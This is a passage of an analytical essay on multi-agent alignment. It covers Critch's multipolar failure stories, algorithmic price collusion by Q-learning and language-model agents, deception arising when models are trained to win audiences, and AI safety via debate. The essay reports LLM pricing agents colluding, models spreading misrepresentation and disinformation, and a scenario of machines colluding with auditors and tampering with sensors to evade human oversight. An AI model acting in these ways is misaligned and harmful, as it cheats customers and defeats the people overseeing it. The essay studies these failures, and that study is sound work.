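For a GAN, we would also need to know who corrects its errors. The measurements by Berard and colleagues imply that many trained GANs would recover from a small enough push, though they may not recover from a large one. But Berard and colleagues also selected the parameters that had performed best during training, and Schäfer and colleagues stopped training while the images were good, before it could diverge. In runs like these, people partly steer the outcome by choosing when to stop, which copy to keep and which settings to try next.

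Experimenters could test this directly by scrambling both networks halfway through a run, leaving every setting alone, and recording how often the pictures recovered from disturbances of different sizes. They would then repeat the test with people free to change learning rates or restore an earlier copy. If the pictures usually recovered in both conditions, there would be good reason to say that the joint process has the goal of matching its data. If they recovered only when people stepped in, the goal would belong to those people, or to the larger system that includes them.

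## Which level matters for alignment

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an aligned system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do" (AXRP podcast interview, 2021). This definition is about goals, so to apply it to self-play we have to decide whose goals to examine. It also doesn't specify who "you" are, which matters when a system serves its owner at everyone else's expense.

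### The case for the trained policy

When training ends, people use a trained policy, not the path the players took together. A network that circles in the disc game stops circling when its updates stop. The circling determined where the network ended up, but users then deal with one fixed network and whatever it pursues.

People can also test a trained policy in unfamiliar situations, as Go researchers did when they trained adversaries against KataGo. They can inspect its internals, train it further or decide not to release it. The joint process has no parameters of its own, so changing it means changing a player or the rules under which the players meet. Because training can leave proxy goals in a network, checking the losses does not replace checking the trained policy.

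These are good reasons to test every policy before release, but such tests may not be enough. Trained policies can meet one another, and when they respond to each other's moves, they may behave in ways that none would alone. Jørgensen and colleagues give two examples. Agents that each act sensibly may quickly use up a shared resource, and agents with individually harmless abilities may combine them to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

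### Harm that no participant aims at

The best-known argument for looking at the whole is Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The group also gets there no matter who is in front. By the working definition, the group has a goal, although in this case every member shares it.

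Critch's main story is about a goal that no person has. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. They sell people goods so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case against them, and eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks, which the companies bypassed in the original story, automate and keep up with them. All three versions end the same way because competition favours faster production, no matter who produces.

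Critch prefers not to call such a process an agent, expecting the label to cause more confusion than it is worth. The post instead describes the disaster either as something many agents each contributed to or as the result of competitive pressure that gradually excluded people. The first description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. Critch considers both remedies valuable and probably necessary. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, commented as tkgilbert that roles and market structure can explain such failures better than particular firms can. This would mean asking, for example, whether there are monopolies or whether companies control their regulators.

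*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may conflict. Agents may also cooperate when people need them to compete, which the report calls collusion. None of these failures requires an agent to have a goal that its own user would reject.

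### Whether aligned companies would behave this way

Christiano replied to Critch that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Software trying to benefit shareholders would also produce efficiently and trade with other automated companies, but it would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, presumably including breathable air. If competition were pushing every company towards disaster, an aligned automated chief executive would warn the board.

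Critch answered by describing a company board that gradually gives up control to an automated chief executive. At first the executive checks its plans with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to make more decisions alone, even though the executive warns that these decisions will suit the board less well. The boards of competing companies would all prefer that everyone kept the checks, but they fail to agree. If a system keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants, Christiano considers it plainly misaligned. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks competition can reduce it.

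Much of the disagreement is about how much it costs to keep serving people. Suppose an economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the fall is only about 31 per cent. Critch agrees that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but expects that companies or countries that neglect human values will gain a larger advantage early on. The argument depends on the size of that advantage, which neither of them had measured.

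Another reply proposed a disaster scenario without any misaligned machines. Two countries rely on AI military advisers that serve them honestly but bargain badly. The advisers recommend automatic retaliation because they expect it to keep the peace, but it leads to a war that nobody can stop in time. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to systems that were so bad at forecasting. His objection makes the scenario less likely, but the scenario still shows that good intentions in every agent don't guarantee a good result.

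A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which each machine is at fault. People train machines to produce results that look good in hindsight. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by adding penalties and sensors, but eventually the machines tamper with the sensors. All the machines achieve their goal of good reports, and humans lose control. Both stories end in much the same way, so we can't find the fault from the outcome alone. We need cases in which experimenters can change the agents and the game separately.

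### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software is such a case. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as learning programs producing prices above the competitive level without anyone designing the programs to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that quite simple programs can do this.

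Each firm in their simulated market used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every record s of recent prices and every price a that it could charge next. The entry estimates the profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the program moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards

π + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where π is the profit it has just made, s′ is the new record of prices, and δ is a number below 1 that gives the weight of the next period. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random. It treats its rival's past prices as part of its surroundings, much as the gradient players in earlier sections treat one another as fixed.

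Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. Prices typically ended somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one program undercut the other, a period of low prices followed, and then both gradually returned to high ones. The effect was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial.

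A small example shows why a program might learn this. Suppose each firm charges a high or a low price. Each earns 10 per period if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 15 and its rival earns 2. In a single period, a firm earns more with the low price whatever its rival does, so the competitive result is for both to charge it.

Now let δ be 0.9. Charging the high price forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If undercutting once leads to two periods of low prices and then a return to high ones, it is worth

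15 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 100 = 98.16.

A program with accurate estimates would therefore keep its price high. If its rival did not react, undercutting once would be worth 15 + 0.9 × 100 = 105, so the program would do it.

Each program pursues its own long-run profit, which is exactly what its owner wants, so the fault is not in the program's goal unless we think that goal should include customers' interests. We don't need to attribute a goal to the pair either. A single owner of both firms who wanted the highest total profit would never start a price war, which in the example cuts the total from 20 to 12 per period. Assuming that the pair wants high total profit therefore predicts the usual prices fairly well but not the punishment. Assuming that each firm wants its own long-run profit does predict the punishment. High prices are profitable because in this game the same firms meet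 repeatedly and can see what the other charged.

This suggests hiding past prices so that firms cannot punish undercutting. Without memory of past prices, firms could not collude in the economists' sense, which requires a system of rewards and punishments, but customers might still pay too much. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which firms chose how much to produce. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than programs that had memory and did weigh future profits. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs without memory had failed to learn the best strategy.

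The experiment also provides little evidence about speed. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, which would take centuries at one price change a day, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models that set prices

Language models do not have to learn pricing from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same kind of market. Each model received plain-language instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and after every period it was shown all the prices and its own sales. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the model was not told that its competitor was a program. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports the same result for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning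 setting.

The wording of the instructions affected the size of the increase. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and another pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels and led the models to write more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning.

To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. When the simulation resumed, the model set substantially higher prices. The models also tended to answer low prices with low prices, and this reaction faded over several periods.

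These models are trained policies whose parameters stay fixed while they set prices, so the pattern can arise without further training. An inspector would find nothing improper in one model's instructions, and a test against a competitor that never changed its prices would not reveal any retaliation. The inspector would have to test the model against a competitor that responds to its prices.

Agents can also restrict competition without fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models choose quantities of several goods instead of prices, and they divide the market among themselves.

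### Winning customers with false claims

In the pricing experiments, the harm depends on how the agents respond to one another. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) appears to offer a similar case. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name Moloch for forces that keep a system going even though everyone in it hates the result. El and Zou trained eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama to win customers, votes or attention on social media.

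In the sales task, a model read a product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, read the pitches but not the description, and each chose one. The model then learned to imitate the pitch that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

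This can increase the number of false claims even if customers only mildly prefer exaggeration. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's pitches exaggerate, and that an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time. Exactly one pitch exaggerates in 18 per cent of pairs, and it wins in 10.8 per cent of all pairs. Both pitches exaggerate in another 1 per cent. A model that learned to imitate the winners perfectly would therefore exaggerate 11.8 per cent of the time, an increase of almost a fifth in a single round.

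The table gives some of the results. Each gain is the trained model's percentage of wins against the original model, minus 50.

| Task, model and method | Gain in points | Problem measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, imitation only | 0.08 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation only | 2.41 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
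| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales figures don't measure whether a pitch's claims are supported by the product description. After training with text feedback, the model wrote in one pitch that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the description did not mention.

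El and Zou describe the results as a trade of alignment for competitive success, but the figures support this unevenly. Llama's misrepresentation in the sales task rose by 0.32 percentage points, which would explain only 0.32 of the 5.93 points gained even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, unless the model that checked the pitches missed many false claims. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half with almost no gain in sales. On social media, disinformation could account for up to 3.13 of Qwen's 7.51 points, while Llama won more readers and spread less disinformation.

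The paper's summary also makes the connection look tighter than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. With a second set of simulated people, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

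The experiment shows that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, even when its instructions forbid dishonesty. But it doesn't show that competition between learners is the cause. Both pitches came from the same model, and the audience never changed. A single model scored on how much customers liked each pitch would have had the same incentive. The fault was in the loss, which measured approval but not accuracy. Scoring pitches against the product description could have removed the incentive. Competition would matter at the level of companies if they felt forced to train their models this way because their rivals did, but the experiment had no rival companies.

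### Debate as a deliberate contest

The game could also have let each model see the other's pitch and point out that silicone was not in the description.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a contest of this kind in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater only for winning. The designers want the truth, which neither debater's reward measures directly, and they rely on the contest to produce it.

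Suppose a judge wants the total of 1,024 receipts but has time to read only one. Debater A states a total. If B disputes it, A must split it into a total for each half of the receipts, and B chooses a half to dispute. After ten rounds, the judge reads the one receipt left. If A's original total was false, at least one half must have a false total at every stage, so B can follow the error down to a single receipt. If A has told the truth throughout, B has no error to find. An honest debater who plays well therefore wins in either role.

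Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge who quickly checks a proof from one system can settle only the class of problems called NP. With perfectly played debates, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

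For debate to work, the judge must get the last step right, and the opponent must be able to find the false half. Both can fail when the subject is less clear-cut than a pile of receipts. Training must also produce debaters who play well, but players can cycle instead of improving, as the zero-sum games in earlier sections show. Debaters that are copies of one model may share a blind spot, as KataGo and its training opponents did with rings, and the judge might then see no dispute. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents fail together, the failure can look like genuine agreement. Debate also fails if the debaters come to act as one agent, because they could then agree to leave a falsehood unchallenged.

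In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters chose them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Reading debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent and model judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent, compared with answering without help. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weaker model judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was mixed on other tasks. Debate therefore seems to work best when one debater can quote evidence that the judge can check.

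Designers can also make selfish parts cooperate. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes programs made of many small traders. At each step the traders bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner, takes an action, collects any reward and sells the right to the next winner.

Suppose a trader can take a reward of 4 now, after which nothing more is available, or can prepare a situation in which either of two other traders could earn 10. Those two will bid up the price of that situation to about 10, so the first trader earns more by preparing it than by taking the 4, even though it never collects the larger reward itself. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite a proof that if each sale is a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the traders can reach an equilibrium that is the best possible policy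 for the whole. Unlike gradient players, these traders have wealth, and a trader that keeps making bad purchases can no longer afford to act.

### Which level predicts behaviour

Pricing gives some support to Critch's idea that a result can depend little on who carries it out. Q-learning tables and language models work very differently, yet both keep prices high in this market. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. They cite a study of human managers in which those with greater cognitive skill preferred to keep prices high, while others overestimated the profit from undercutting. Someone who knew only the game could therefore predict that prices would probably exceed the competitive level. They would need to know about the agents and their instructions to predict by how much, or what would happen after one firm cut its price.

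The game explains less about the models in *Moloch's Bargain*. The same task and training method increased disinformation in Qwen's posts and reduced it in Llama's, so any prediction would have to start from what each model already tended to write.

The designer's choice of game matters most when the same players compete under different rules. Moloch's Bargain and debate both train a model to win a judge's approval against a rival. But only a debater faces a reply, so we should expect false claims to win less approval in debate, provided the judge can recognise a good reply.

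### Which level people can correct

Whether it is enough to correct one agent depends on how the others respond. Suppose one firm in the pricing example replaces its program with one that always charges the low price. Its rival can then earn 6 per period by matching that price or 2 by staying high, so it will match. Customers get low prices from both firms although only one program was replaced. But the firm that replaced its program now earns 6 instead of 10, so it would need a reason to accept the loss.

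In Critch's story, correcting one company does not help, because the careful company loses business and the others carry on. The companies would all have to change together, or somebody would have to change the rules. Critch notes that changing a whole group can be easier than it sounds. The simplest way to stop one person from going to the restaurant may be to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

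Rules can also be more dependable than instructions to individual agents. Small changes in the wording of instructions altered the prices the language models set, so a regulator would struggle to list which instructions are acceptable. But the owner of an online marketplace decides which sellers customers see first and what the sellers learn about one another. Fish and colleagues point to research on how such choices could protect customers from colluding programs. In a training run, the designers control everything, including the losses, the opponents and when training stops. After release they may control only their own policy, which is a good reason to test it against other agents beforehand.

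### Who is responsible

A process can be the best predictor of harm, but it cannot be held responsible for that harm. Nobody can fine or question a price war, for example, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations that could have known about the danger and acted on it.

Current law fits some of these cases better than others. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a company that publishes a false claim about silicone can be liable whether a person or a model wrote it. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition law typically targets explicit agreements between rivals, but programs can learn to punish undercutting without such an agreement. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, nevertheless said in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance," and he has warned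 companies that they need to understand how their pricing technology works.

People who choose the game share the responsibility, even if they control none of the agents. They include marketplaces that set the rules for sellers, and AI companies that decide what customers may train models to do. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election task, but they knew of no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media. A company that chooses the game for its own tests has less excuse for missing the effects of interaction. Before it lets a program set prices, it can run two copies against each other and see whether they start punishing each other for charging less.
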